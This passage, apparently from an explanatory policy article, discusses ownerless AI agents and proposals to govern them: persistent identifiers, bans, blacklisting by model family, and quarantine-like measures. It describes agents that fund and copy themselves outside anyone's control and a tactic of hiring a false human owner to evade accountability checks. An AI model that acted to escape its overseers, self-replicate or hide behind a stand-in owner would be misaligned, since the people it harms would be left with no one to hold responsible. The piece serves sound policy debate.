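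This thought experiment shows that the attacks are conceivable but does not measure how likely they are. The final attack does not need a very capable AI, since an anonymous human creator could hire a false owner today. But the conclusion may be too pessimistic about checks that make a person legally responsible. If the rules required the owner to sign a liability agreement and appear before an official once a year, victims could sue a hired stand-in. People would charge much more to accept that liability than to provide a face scan, though some poor or desperate people might still agree.

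### Proposals for agents with no owner

Hyperdimensional considers it inevitable that some agents will cover their own costs and answer to nobody, partly because its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents deliberately. The newsletter proposes persistent identifiers for all agents, which would link any agent acting for a person to that person. Agents with no owner could also register and do lawful business, but those that committed crimes would lose access to the legitimate economy, and authorities would freeze their assets. People could still speak anonymously online but could not rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

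The newsletter opposes a complete ban because it would push ownerless agents towards crime, much as drug prohibition made parts of the drug trade worse. The comparison is weaker for a ban aimed at creators, because most of them have something to lose. Qu and colleagues reply to such arguments that legal risk may not deter people who act from ideology or malice, especially if launching an agent is cheap. A ban would therefore probably reduce the number of ownerless agents but leave some of the worst.

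One version of the proposal would attach the identifier to the model family, so crimes by some ownerless agents could get every ownerless agent using the same model blacklisted. This is meant to encourage AI systems that help build future models to make those models behave better. But it would punish agents for what others did, and a competitor could get a model blacklisted by committing crimes with it.

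Another reader was angry that people in the AI industry call the outcome inevitable while continuing to build the technology. A third wrote that an identity system shows who is accountable for a decision but not whether the decision was right, and could lead people to assume that it was. In Magpie's case, a registry could have listed quill as the owner from the first day without anyone questioning the art purchases.

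Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They borrow their categories from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* People tolerated foxes, which had no owner but did limited harm, and killed wolves, which were dangerous and beyond control. An ownerless agent with $50 that posts jokes resembles a fox. For agents that resemble wolves, Hu and Fangting expect something closer to quarantine than killing. Websites would delist the agent, issuers would freeze its stablecoins, and data services would refuse to serve it.

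Governments have not yet built such a system. The Business Times' *AI agents, we're going to need to see some ID* reports that NIST is considering verifiable digital passports for agents, and the UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. ITWeb argues that an agent can already buy the services it needs to fund and copy itself, and that no current regulation addresses an agent that leaves no operator to punish. For now, the most practical step for an injured person is to trace the money quickly and ask the issuer, or the exchange that receives it, to freeze it.
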